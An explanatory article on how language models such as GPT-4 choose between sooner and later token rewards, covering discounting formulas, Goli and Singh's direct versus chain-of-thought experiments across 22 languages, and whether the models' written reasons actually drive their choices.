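# Chain-of-thought prompting and the reasons language models give for choosing sooner or later rewards

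## Sooner or later rewards, and asking a model to reason first

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Economists and psychologists usually study it by offering a person a smaller amount of money soon (the sooner option) or a larger amount after a longer wait (the later option). They vary the amounts and dates, and work out from the answers how steeply the person discounts future rewards. More recently, researchers have put the same questions to language models. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,562 tokens in 25 months, among many other choices. The tokens are a made-up unit of pay, which avoids differences between currencies.

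The later option arrives 24 months after the sooner one and pays 25% a year for the wait (1,000 × 1.25² ≈ 1,562), which is far more than most savings accounts pay. Someone may still have good reasons to take the 1,000. When GPT-4 was told to explain itself before choosing, it wrote about how urgently one might need the tokens and what else one could do with them in the meantime. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before choosing is called chain-of-thought prompting, while asking for the choice alone is called direct prompting. It is unclear whether reasons of this kind shape the choice or merely accompany it.

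### The discount rate and two formulas for it

The discount rate is how fast a reward loses value to the chooser as its delay grows, so a higher rate means less patience. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016), a review of the experimental literature, distinguishes it from the interest rate, which is what savings earn or loans cost. In the question above, the rate on offer is 25%. If delay is all that matters, a chooser should wait if their discount rate is below 25% and take the 1,000 if it is above.

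Economists traditionally assume that every year of delay takes off the same share of a reward's value. This is exponential discounting:

V = r / (1 + δ)^t

Here V is the value today of a reward r that arrives in t years, and δ is the yearly discount rate. For a chooser with δ = 1, or 100% a year, the 1,562 tokens in 25 months are worth 1,562 / 2^(25/12) ≈ 369 tokens today. The 1,000 tokens in one month are worth about 944, so this chooser takes the 1,000 tokens.

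Psychologists more often use hyperbolic discounting:

V = r / (1 + kD)

In this formula, D is the delay in days and k is the discount rate. The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices, includes one between $19 now and $25 in 53 days. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a study that used the questionnaire, assigns this pair a k of 0.006. Someone with that k finds the two options equally good, because 25 / (1 + 0.006 × 53) ≈ 19.

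The two formulas give different results when both rewards are delayed further. If the $19 and the $25 each come a year later, the same k makes them worth about $5.96 and $7.13 today, so a chooser who was undecided now prefers to wait. Under exponential discounting, the chooser would stay undecided however long the added delay. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, describes the hyperbolic pattern as diminishing impatience, in which the chooser is less patient about the near future than about the far future and can switch from the later option to the sooner one as the dates approach. Under hyperbolic discounting, k also has no single equivalent in percent per year. A k of 0.006 corresponds to a compound rate of roughly 560% a year over 53 days, and 219% over a full year. This makes studies of language models harder to compare, because Goli and Singh estimate δ while *Temporal Preference Concepts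 and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives its results as k.

Someone who takes 1,000 tokens sooner over 1,562 later has a discount rate of at least 25% a year, but that single choice sets no upper limit on the rate. Experimenters therefore hold the dates fixed and raise the later reward step by step. Suppose the chooser still refuses 2,250 tokens (50% a year) but accepts 3,062 (75%). The indifference point, the size of the later reward at which the chooser switches, lies between those amounts, and the discount rate lies between 50% and 75%.

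### What can look like impatience

These calculations assume that delay is the only drawback of the later option. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) argue in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that this assumption is unsafe. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and reserve "time preference" for simply wanting the benefit sooner. A choice between dated payments reflects both, and their review discusses the other factors that can affect it.

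Doubt about payment is probably the most familiar. Experimenters tell people to assume that the later reward will certainly come, but it is unclear whether people do, or can. Frederick and colleagues cite an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, who offered one group 100 florins (then the Dutch currency) immediately or 110 florins in a month. 82% took the immediate money. Another group chose between a 50% chance of the same immediate payment and a 50% chance of the same later one, and only 39% chose the sooner option. Much of what looked like impatience in the first group seems to have been a preference for certainty, which only the immediate payment offered. Cheung concludes that both payments must be equally credible and equally easy to collect, or the researcher will overestimate impatience.

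People may also choose the sooner reward because money that arrives early can earn interest, and the interest they give up by waiting is an opportunity cost. Someone who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years may expect to more than double the $100 by then, which takes a return of a little over 7% a year. But according to the review, this cannot explain why someone with several thousand dollars in a 4% account would turn down $150 next year for $100 today. It also doesn't explain the choices people made when the US military cut its numbers and offered departing personnel either a lump sum or a yearly payment. One typical offer was $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The yearly payments were equivalent to a return of about 17.5% a year when the interest rate was 7%, yet over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Similarly, if a language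 model takes the 1,000 tokens and gives investment as its reason, the argument holds only if the tokens could earn more than 25% a year.

Inflation is another reason to prefer early money, since the same sum buys less later. People who expect to be richer in the future also have a reason to prefer it, because an extra $100 will add less to their lives then. Both reasons raise the measured discount rate even when a person isn't impatient.

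The evidence on present need is mixed. A person with a bill due and no way to borrow may take the sooner reward even if the later one is much larger. Jerry Hausman's 1979 study of air-conditioner purchases, which the review discusses, is consistent with this. The discount rate implied by what people bought was 39% for households with incomes under $10,000 and 8.9% for those with incomes between $25,000 and $35,000. But a later study of a hypothetical energy-saving device found no such role for income. The pull of an immediate reward is even less clear, and Frederick and colleagues are unsure whether to count it as part of time preference or as something that distorts the measurement.

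Frederick and colleagues use a 1989 experiment to show how hard it can be to separate these factors from time preference. Uri Benzion and two colleagues asked people to imagine arriving to collect their earnings and hearing that the "financially solid" institute was "temporarily short of funds", then to say how much it would have to pay later to make up for the wait. The answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year. But the participants had lived through three-digit inflation, could have earned real interest on the money, and had good reason to doubt an institute that had just failed to pay them. Frederick and colleagues conclude that such considerations might explain the answers entirely, without any pure time preference. Cohen and colleagues, who review a larger literature, make the weaker claim that factors other than time preference partly drive choices between earlier and later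 money.

This is why it is useful to ask choosers for their reasons. Two people can have the same indifference point, one because they distrust the payer and the other because they have a good investment waiting. A guarantee of payment would change only the first person's choices, and a fall in investment returns would change only the second's. Both have the same discount rate, but we could distinguish them if they explained their reasons honestly and accurately. Goli and Singh hoped to use a model's reasons in a similar way, as a source of hypotheses to test on people.

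A language model has no expenses and will never receive the reward, so when it writes that a need may be urgent, it cannot be describing its own finances. Whether writing this affects its choice is a separate, empirical question.

### Writing the reasons before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a way to improve models' answers to arithmetic problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples before each new question, with the intermediate steps written out. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the share that the largest GPT and PaLM models solved.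 It helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Smaller models of that period wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without the method.

Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and found that just adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised scores considerably. Goli and Singh's instruction, "Think step by step, and explain your decision", also includes no examples.

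It works, when it works, because of how a model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token in this sense being a word or a piece of a word (nothing to do with the tokens on offer as pay). At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. One of them joins the text and the process repeats. Under direct prompting the choice follows straight after the question, so it comes from the distribution P(choice | question). Under chain-of-thought prompting the model first produces some reasons, and these become part of the text on which the choice depends. Over many runs, the chance of a given choice is a sum over all the reasons the model might write:

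P(choice | question) = Σ P(reasons | question) × P(choice | question, reasons)

The question here includes the instruction to reason, which may itself shift the answer a little. The last factor, the probability of the answer given the question and the reasons, matters most. A paragraph about unreliable payers can push the model towards the sooner option only if this probability varies with the reasons. Otherwise the paragraph has no effect on the choice, however sensible it sounds. Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that they will.

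A reason written after a choice cannot have influenced it. Wei and colleagues tested the order on arithmetic and found that models did about as well with the reasoning after the answer as with no reasoning. Models did no better with a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so the extra length does not explain why reasoning first helped. Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought a window on how the model "might have arrived at a particular answer" but left open what computation produced that answer.

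Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that chain-of-thought prompting produces large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. An intertemporal choice is only partly a mathematics problem. A model can work out that 1,562 tokens amounts to 25% a year, which is useful for assessing the offer, but whether 25% is enough has no correct answer, so researchers cannot grade the reasoning by the choice it leads to.

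### Models that reason unprompted

Newer models often need no such instruction. A reasoning model is one that has learned in training to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer, without being asked. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential method for training one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek first trained a version by trial and error alone. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format, and the model had no human-written reasoning to imitate. That version reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final model DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and further rounds of training.

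Asking a model to think step by step is much less useful with reasoning models. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that it brought these models only marginal gains and made them 20% to 80% slower.

The bigger change for the study of choices is that the comparison with direct prompting gets harder to run. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the developer guide for its GPT-5.5 generation, lists "none" among the possible settings for reasoning effort, though the available settings vary by model. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models as of November 2026, lists several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users cannot turn off. A researcher who asks one of these models for only "(1) or (2)" may get a bare choice that follows several paragraphs of hidden reasoning, or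 one that follows none, since the model can skip the reasoning when a request is simple.

Both companies show users summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and at Anthropic a different model writes the summaries. The reasons a researcher reads there may therefore be a paraphrase of the reasoning that preceded the choice. If the researcher takes the reasons from the visible answer instead, the model may have written them after already choosing in its hidden reasoning. They would then be after-the-fact explanations, even though they appear before the choice in the answer.

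### Three questions about the reasons

It is easy to run together three things that need different evidence.

An attribute is any feature of the options or the situation that can count for or against an option, such as the delay, the amount or the risk of non-payment. It is a stated reason if it appears in the model's response as a consideration in the choice. Finding stated reasons requires only a large set of responses and a way to sort them by topic.

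To test whether writing out reasons changes a model's choices, a researcher has to compare its choices with and without the written reasoning, keeping the model and the offers the same. A difference would show that the exercise as a whole has an effect, but not which part of it is responsible. A sentence about risk might have changed the choice, or the model might have worked out the interest rate while reasoning and used that. People can also choose differently when they have to give reasons first.

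A driver is an attribute whose change would change the model's choice, whether or not the model names it. Stated reasons are faithful if they match the drivers, which can be tested by altering the attributes. For example, if a model cited the risk of non-payment, one can guarantee the payment and see whether it now waits for the 1,562 tokens. If it still takes the 1,000, that risk did not decide the choice, at least for this offer. The test can also reveal a driver the model left out. Swapping the order of the two options, for instance, might flip the choice even though the model never mentioned order.

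Any combination of these answers is possible. A model might mention uncertainty in every response and still choose exactly as it would have without writing out its reasoning. Its stated reasons could even be faithful in that case, if the risk of non-payment also drove the choices it made without written reasoning.

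## GPT-4's choices with and without written reasons

Goli and Singh gave GPT-4 the same offers with direct and chain-of-thought prompting. It chose the later option 16% of the time when it gave only its choice, and 34.5% when it wrote its reasons first.

They call the second procedure a chain-of-thought conjoint. In a conjoint survey, a standard tool of market research, people choose between options whose features vary, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each feature matters to them. In this one, only the size and date of the later reward varied.

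Goli and Singh's *Exploring the Influence of Language on Time-Reward Perceptions in Large Language Models* (2023), the earliest version of the study, covered only GPT-3.5 and involved no written reasoning. They later added GPT-4 and the chain-of-thought conjoint, and *Marketing Science* published the result as *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024). The detailed shares and discount rates come from the last preprint, dated February 2024. The abstract of the published article gives the same findings without figures, and Goli and Singh have made replication files available through the journal. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 2023 models, and many later ones are far more patient, so the numbers shouldn't be read as describing language models in general.

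### The offers and the two prompts

Every question set 1,000 tokens in one month against a larger reward later. The extra wait took nine values between one month and three years, and the yearly interest rate took seven: 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and 200%. With d for the extra wait in months and i for the interest rate, the later reward was

r₂ = 1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12)

This gives 1,004 tokens for waiting one extra month at 5%, and 27,000 for waiting three extra years at 200%.

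Goli and Singh always delayed the sooner reward to keep the pull of an immediate one out of the measurement, so GPT-4's impatience cannot have come from an offer of immediate payment. In experiments on people, delaying the sooner payment makes a large difference. *Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1999 study by Coller and Williams that estimated an average discount rate of 71% when the sooner payment was immediate, and about 30 percentage points less when both payments were in the future.

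Goli and Singh asked their questions in 22 languages, including the ten with the most native speakers, and had a separate instance of GPT translate the prompts from English. Nine waits, seven interest rates and 22 languages make 1,386 combinations. GPT-3.5 answered each one 100 times. GPT-4 answered each one only ten times with direct prompting and ten times with reasoning, or 13,860 choices per method, because it cost about 30 times as much and OpenAI limited the number of queries. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 so that repeated answers would vary.

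The direct prompt told the model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens. It said the model did not need to explain its choice and should "simply answer with (1) or (2)". Models sometimes reply to such requests that, as an AI, they have no preferences. To avoid this, Goli and Singh replaced the model's opening reply with one in which it agreed to act as a participant and pick an option. They could do this because the model keeps no memory between queries, so the researcher sends it the whole conversation each time. They asked each question in a new conversation, right after this exchange. The resulting shares therefore describe a model that has already agreed to choose, and don't show how often it would have declined.

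In the chain-of-thought version, the researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision, instead of asking for only an answer. GPT-4 replied with a passage of text rather than a number, so they used a second query to extract the choice.

They also shuffled the order, so that the sooner option came first in half of the questions and second in the other half. GPT-3.5 was known to favour whichever option came first. Shuffling stops this bias from helping either option overall, but does not remove it. A model that always answered "(1)" would choose the later option in exactly half of the questions, so any bias of this kind pulls the measured share towards 50%.

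### How often the models waited

Under direct prompting, GPT-3.5 chose the later option 22% of the time on average and GPT-4 16%, so the more advanced model was less patient. Both models' choices varied widely by language. GPT-4 chose the later option 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, compared with 37.2% and 6.6% for GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later option more often in most of the languages.

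Reasoning also made GPT-4 more responsive to the interest rate. Under both prompts, it chose the later reward more often as the rate rose, but the increase was steeper with reasoning.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about equally often as interest rose from 5% to 200% a year, although the reward for a three-year wait rose from 1,157 tokens to 27,000. When Goli and Singh compared offers within the same language and delay, they estimated that another 1,000 tokens raised the chance of waiting by 0.1 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

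No discounting model can produce this pattern. In both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value today is its amount multiplied by a factor that depends only on the delay. If the delay stays at three years and the reward rises from 1,157 tokens to 27,000, its value today rises 23-fold, so the chooser should wait more often. Random error doesn't explain the pattern either. A chooser who picked at random would also ignore the interest rate, but would wait about half the time, not 22%.

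To check whether GPT-3.5 could compare the amounts, Goli and Singh offered it two rewards on the same date, such as 1,000 or 1,041 tokens, both in two months. It picked the larger one 74% of the time, and did so more often as the gap between the amounts widened. They conclude that its preferences were lexicographic, meaning that it chose by date first, and the amounts affected its choice only when the dates were the same.

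That description fits only loosely. A strictly lexicographic chooser would never wait and would never take the smaller of two rewards due on the same day, so Goli and Singh use a version that allows for random error. GPT-3.5 mistakenly took the smaller same-day reward in about a quarter of cases, and some of the 22% of choices in which it took the later reward may have been mistakes as well. It responded to how long it would have to wait, but not to how much it would get for waiting. In one group of ten languages, it waited 31% of the time when the extra delay was under a year and 13.6% of the time when the delay was a year or more.

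Goli and Singh estimated discount rates only for GPT-4, since no discount rate could describe GPT-3.5's choices. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting only on GPT-4, so their data don't show whether reasoning would have made GPT-3.5's choices depend on the rewards.

### Turning the choices into a discount rate

A chooser with a fixed discount rate who never made errors would have a single indifference point at each delay. GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so Goli and Singh used a model of choice that allows for noise. It starts from exponential discounting, with V for the value today of each option, and sets the probability of taking the sooner one at

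P(sooner) = V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

The parameter μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero, the chooser almost always takes the option with the higher value, and when μ is very large, the chooser is about equally likely to take either. If the later option is worth 71% as much as the sooner one, the chooser takes the later option 42% of the time with μ = 1, but only about 3% of the time with μ = 0.1. Goli and Singh estimated δ and μ by maximum likelihood, which finds the pair of values that makes GPT-4's actual choices most probable.

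In this formula, only the ratio of the two values matters. The sooner reward arrives in one month and the later one in 1 + d months, so the ratio is

V_later / V_sooner = [1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12) / (1 + δ)^((1 + d)/12)] ÷ [1,000 / (1 + δ)^(1/12)]

The 1,000 tokens and the first month cancel out, which leaves

V_later / V_sooner = ((1 + i) / (1 + δ))^(d/12)

This is greater than 1 only when i is greater than δ, so the chooser is more likely than not to wait only if the interest rate on offer exceeds its own discount rate. A longer delay widens the difference between the two options but never changes which one is better.

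For GPT-4, δ came out near 1.8 (180% a year) in one group of languages under direct prompting, and near 1.3 (130%) in the same group with reasoning. For an extra wait of 12 months, the ratios work out as follows:

| Interest rate | Later reward (tokens) | Value ratio if δ = 1.8 | Value ratio if δ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,050 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
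| 50% | 1,500 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 1,750 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 200% | 3,000 | 1.07 | 1.30 |

Only the 200% offer is worth waiting for at either value of δ. The offer of 1,562 tokens in 25 months is worth 20% as much as the 1,000 tokens if δ is 1.8 and 30% as much if δ is 1.3.

The table also shows a weakness in the estimates. The questions included no interest rate between 100% and 200%, so without noise, a chooser with a δ of 1.3 and one with a δ of 1.8 would both accept the nine offers that pay 200% and refuse the other 54. Within this range, the estimated δ therefore depends on how often GPT-4 accepted offers that were too low or refused ones that were high enough. If these errors don't follow the pattern that the formula assumes, for instance because GPT-4 favoured whichever option came first, the estimate will be off. Reasoning probably did make GPT-4 more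 patient, but the size of the change is less certain than the estimates suggest.

GPT-4's steeper response to interest is evidence against the possibility that it chose later rewards more often only because its choices had become more erratic. Random errors would normally flatten that response. They could in principle have raised the share of later choices by themselves, since a chooser with a δ of 1.3 or 1.8 would wait in 14% of the questions if it made no errors, while a random chooser would wait in 50%.

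But the steeper response doesn't show that GPT-4 weighed the interest rate more carefully either. In Goli and Singh's formula, improving an offer has the most effect when the chance of waiting is near 50%. The same small improvement has about 60% as much effect at a 16% chance of waiting as it has at 34.5%. Anything that made GPT-4 wait more often would therefore have produced some of the steepening.

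### Patience in 22 languages

The languages were chosen because they differ in how they mark the future. In German one can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go tomorrow to the cinema", where English generally needs "will" or "going to". Linguists say that German has weak future time reference and English has strong. A 2013 study by Chen found that speakers of weak-future languages, such as German and Mandarin, save more and plan further ahead. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), which compares the United States and Japan, describes the evidence for a link between this feature of grammar and patience as now substantial.

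Goli and Singh wanted to know whether a language model would show the same difference. Ten of their languages have weak future time reference and twelve have strong. GPT-3.5 chose the later option about 23% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. For GPT-4 they pooled the choices within each group and estimated a discount rate, with these 95% confidence intervals for δ:

| Prompting of GPT-4 | Weak-future languages | Strong-future languages |
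|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.715–1.948 | 1.948–2.210 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1.206–1.367 | 1.301–1.470 |

Like people, GPT-4 was more patient in the weak-future languages, and this was true under both prompts. In the strong-future languages, the midpoint of the interval for the direct estimate is about 2.1, so on average even the 200% offers were too low for GPT-4 to wait.

Reasoning shrank the difference between the groups from about 0.25 to 0.10, measured between the interval midpoints, and the two intervals with reasoning overlap. A rough calculation from the interval widths puts the difference at 2.8 standard errors without reasoning and 1.7 with it, and researchers usually require about 2. The prompt affected δ much more than the grammar did, since reasoning lowered δ by about 0.5 in one group and 0.7 in the other.

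Even the direct difference is weaker evidence than thousands of choices would suggest, because the comparison is between ten languages and twelve, and individual languages differ enormously. The two extremes, Malay and Russian, happen to fall on the expected sides. The amount of training text and the quality of GPT's translations of the questions also vary by language, and either could affect the choices.

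The ranking of the languages also changed with the method. Goli and Singh expected some change when they added reasoning, because writing out reasons can prime the model with particular ideas. They found it more worrying that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked the languages differently under the same direct prompt. One would expect the rankings to be more stable if they reflected lasting differences between the speakers of these languages.

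### The distance from human discount rates

The human studies that Goli and Singh use for comparison all found δ below 1. GPT-4's δ was above 1 in every language under direct prompting, and still in many languages with reasoning.

One possible explanation is that the model treats made-up tokens differently from money. Goli and Singh tested this by running the questions in English with US dollars and in Danish with kroner. The dollar estimate was 1.188, compared with human estimates of 0.04 to 0.3, and the krone estimate was 1.287, compared with human estimates of 0.28 and 0.252. So GPT-4 was also much less patient than people when the rewards were in real currencies. Goli and Singh don't specify which prompt they used for these runs, and both estimates are closer to the token results with reasoning than to those without, so it is impossible to tell whether naming a currency made any difference.

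The Danish figures are good benchmarks. Harrison, Lau and Williams obtained the 0.28 in *Estimating Individual Discount Rates in Denmark* by testing a representative sample of 268 people with real money. As in the questions for GPT-4, both payments lay in the future. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) reported the 0.252 in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, but argued that such figures are too high. Most people are averse to risk, which suggests that a second thousand kroner is worth less to them than the first. So someone who chooses 1,000 kroner sooner over 2,000 later is less impatient than they seem, because the 2,000 aren't worth twice as much to them. The team measured this effect with separate choices between lotteries, and accounting for it lowered the estimated discount rate to about 10%.

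Goli and Singh made no such correction. Their formula treats 2,000 tokens as worth exactly twice as much as 1,000, so GPT-4's rates are comparable with the uncorrected Danish ones. Its krone rate is roughly four and a half to five times as high. A person with a discount rate of 28% who made no errors would accept every offer that paid 50% or more, which is 36 of the 63 offers, or 57%. GPT-4 accepted 34.5% even with reasoning. Correcting for the falling value of extra tokens might also remove some of its apparent impatience, but that would require lottery questions like the Danish ones.

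Reasoning brought GPT-4 closer to people, which Goli and Singh count in favour of the method, but this is poor evidence that the model reasoned as people do. GPT-4 started out far more impatient than people, so anything that made it more willing to wait would have brought it closer, including a prompt that just told it to be patient. The same shift would make a model less like people if it was already more patient than they are. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that versions of Gemini and Claude were more patient, with a k of 0.0016 against 0.013 for a human control group.

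It is also not entirely clear which people GPT-4 should be compared with. Participants in the human studies chose without having to explain themselves first, whereas GPT-4 wrote out its reasons. Goli and Singh warn against comparing the two directly, because introspection changes people's choices as well. In a 2024 press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, titled *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses*, Goli says that using language models in place of human respondents "could be misleading".

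### What else differed between the two prompts

The offers and the model were the same under both prompts, so something about the chain-of-thought procedure made GPT-4 choose the later reward more often. It is less clear that the written reasons caused this, because the two procedures differed in several other ways.

One prompt told GPT-4 that it didn't need to explain and should just give a number, while the other told it to think. An instruction to think step by step may suggest that the question has a catch or that the careful answer is the right one. This might make the model more likely to choose the later option even before it writes any reasons. Researchers could test this by telling the model to think carefully but making it answer immediately.

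GPT-4 also wrote much more text before choosing. Wei and colleagues used their row of dots to rule out length as the explanation in arithmetic, but Goli and Singh had no such condition. They also didn't have GPT-4 write about something irrelevant first, or give it reasons that someone else had written. If writing a paragraph about the weather had also raised the share to 34.5%, the content of the reasons would be unlikely to explain the increase.

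The second query is a smaller concern. Under direct prompting, GPT-4 gave its choice as a number, but with reasoning, this query had to extract the choice from the text. If the explanation was inconclusive, the query may sometimes have recorded a choice that GPT-4 hadn't clearly made. Such errors would push the share towards 50%, which is the direction it moved.

If the content of the reasoning changed GPT-4's choices, a calculation of the yearly return could explain why they responded more strongly to interest. The topics that Goli and Singh found in the text, which were risk, opportunity cost and urgent need, don't obviously explain the change. All three are normally reasons to take the money early, yet GPT-4 waited more often after writing about them. It may have mentioned them only to dismiss them, for example by noting that it had no urgent need for the tokens.

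## What GPT-4's written reasons mentioned

GPT-4 wrote 13,860 explanations in 22 languages, too many to read one by one. In their preprint *Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) used a topic model to find out what the explanations were about. A topic model sorts the words in a large collection of texts into themes.

### From explanations to topics

Goli and Singh translated the responses into English and reduced the words to their stems, so that "investing" and "invested" would count as the same word. They then used latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, to find groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts.

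The method treats every text as a mixture of a fixed number of topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. To produce a word, an imaginary writer picks a topic at random, according to the text's mixture, and then picks a word at random from that topic. The chance that any given word in response d is the word w is therefore

P(w | d) = Σ θ_dk × φ_kw

Here θ_dk is the share of topic k in response d, φ_kw is the probability of word w in topic k, and the sum runs over all topics. Suppose "invest" makes up 5% of one topic and never occurs in the others. In a response that draws 60% of its words from that topic, about 3% of the words should be "invest". The algorithm starts with only the words and estimates the shares and probabilities that best account for them.

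The researcher chooses how many topics the algorithm should find, then reads the most typical words of each one and labels it. Goli and Singh asked for four topics. They labelled one "risk and uncertainty" and another "urgent needs", and merged the remaining two as investment and opportunity cost.

For example, when GPT-4 explained its choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,562 in 25 months, it discussed how soon one might need the tokens, which falls under urgent needs, and other uses for them, which fall under opportunity cost. The topic model would assign such a response a share of each topic, but those shares would not show whether GPT-4 treated the need as urgent.

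### How the topics varied with the offer

As the extra wait grew, GPT-4 devoted more of its text to risk and uncertainty and less to opportunity cost. As the interest rate rose, it wrote less about opportunity cost and more about urgent needs, while the share about uncertainty stayed about the same.

Both patterns are somewhat reasonable. A payer with a 10% chance of defaulting each year has a 0.9% chance of defaulting within a month and a 27% chance within three years, so default is a bigger concern when the wait is long. An investment might well beat an offer of 5% a year, but hardly any would beat 200%, so someone who turns down 200% needs a different reason, such as a bill to pay.

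The delay pattern alone doesn't support the suggestion in INFORMS's press release that these results can help explain why people have different discount rates over different time horizons. If the yearly chance of default is constant, the total risk grows with the wait, but it adds the same amount to the yearly discount rate. A 10% yearly chance adds about 11% a year, whether the wait is one month or three years. For the rate to fall at longer delays, as it often does in people, the yearly risk would have to fall too. The amount of text about risk doesn't show whether GPT-4 assumed this.

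The topic shares in a response add up to one, so if one rises, at least one other must fall. If an explanation has 40 words about risk and 60 about opportunity cost, and GPT-4 adds 50 words about risk and changes nothing else, the share for opportunity cost drops from 60% to 40%. The decline in talk of opportunity cost at longer delays could therefore be a side effect of the extra talk about risk. With interest rates, the share for uncertainty barely moved, so the fall in the share for opportunity cost and the rise in the share for urgent needs are one finding. Counting the words on each topic would show which topics changed.

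### How the topics varied with language

Goli and Singh also compared the strong-future and weak-future languages, using a regression that held the delay and the interest rate fixed:

| Topic | Difference in strong-future languages | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and uncertainty | −0.209 | 0.025 |
| Opportunity cost | +0.138 | 0.015 |
| Urgent needs | −0.083 | 0.021 |

In the strong-future languages, GPT-4 wrote less about risk and urgent needs and more about opportunity cost. Goli and Singh connect this to corporate finance research on how language relates to companies' savings and banks' risk-taking.

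The regression used normalised shares, so its coefficients are not percentage points. They are probably proportions of each topic's average share. If each of the four original topics took up a quarter of the text on average, the differences would be about 5 percentage points less on risk, 7 more on opportunity cost (which combines two topics) and 2 less on urgent needs. These differences nearly cancel out, as they should, because the shares add up to 100%.

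The differences are modest compared with the variation between individual responses. Language group, delay and interest rate together account for only 9% to 17% of the variation in each topic. The standard errors are probably too small, because Goli and Singh treated the 1,386 combinations of language, delay and interest rate as independent observations, even though there are only 22 languages.

Translation may also have affected the result. One of the most typical words in the risk topic was "chip", which is probably a mistranslation of "token". If "chip" appeared often in the translated responses from some languages, the topic model would have given those responses a high share of the risk topic even if GPT-4 had written little about risk. Replacing "chip" with "token" and rerunning the topic model would show how much this matters. The number of topics and the decision to merge two of them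 could also have changed the results. With eight topics, for instance, doubt about payment and doubt about one's own future needs might have formed separate topics that followed different patterns.

### Mentioning a reason and weighing it

The language results make it harder to treat the topics GPT-4 mentioned as causes of its choices. GPT-4 was more patient in the weak-future languages, but in those languages it also wrote more about risk and urgent needs, which normally favour the sooner option. If writing more about risk meant giving it more weight in the choice, GPT-4 should have been less patient in those languages, unless something else offset the effect.

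GPT-4 may have raised these considerations only to dismiss them, but latent Dirichlet allocation can't detect this, because it ignores the order of words, and researchers usually remove very common words such as "not" before they run it. The following sentences are invented, but they show how much gets lost:

| Sentence | Topic | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|
| I may need the tokens soon. | Urgent needs | Sooner |
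| I do not need the tokens soon. | Urgent needs | Later |
| The later payment may never arrive. | Risk and uncertainty | Sooner |
| There is no risk that the later payment won't arrive. | Risk and uncertainty | Later |
| I could invest the 1,000 tokens. | Opportunity cost | Sooner |
| I could not invest the tokens at 25% a year. | Opportunity cost | Later |

GPT-4's reasons mentioned urgent needs more often when interest was higher, but this finding is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4 also chose the later option more often when interest was high. The mentions may have been reasons for still choosing the sooner option, or statements that there was no urgent need, which would support waiting.

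Even when the direction is clear, the amount of text about a factor is a poor measure of its importance. A response can discuss risk for three sentences and then give the return as the deciding reason in one. The INFORMS press release says that the method revealed how different factors "were weighted", but the topic shares show only how much GPT-4 wrote about each factor.

Goli and Singh have a choice and a set of topic shares for every response, so their data would allow a more direct comparison. For the same language and offer, one could check whether GPT-4 chose the sooner option more often when more of its response was about risk. A positive result wouldn't prove that writing about risk caused the choice, since GPT-4 could have already been likely to choose the sooner option and produced reasons to match. But if there were no relationship, it would be hard to argue that the amount GPT-4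 wrote about risk affected its choice.

### Reasons as hypotheses

Goli and Singh offer the topics only as hypotheses about why preferences differ between groups or situations. Researchers would then test these hypotheses on people.

GPT-4's written reasons can suggest hypotheses about people even if those reasons had no effect on its own choices. For example, GPT-4 mentioned risk, which might matter to people. To test this, a researcher could guarantee the later payment for half of the participants. If worry about non-payment grows with delay, the guarantee should affect choices more when the wait is three years than when it is one month.

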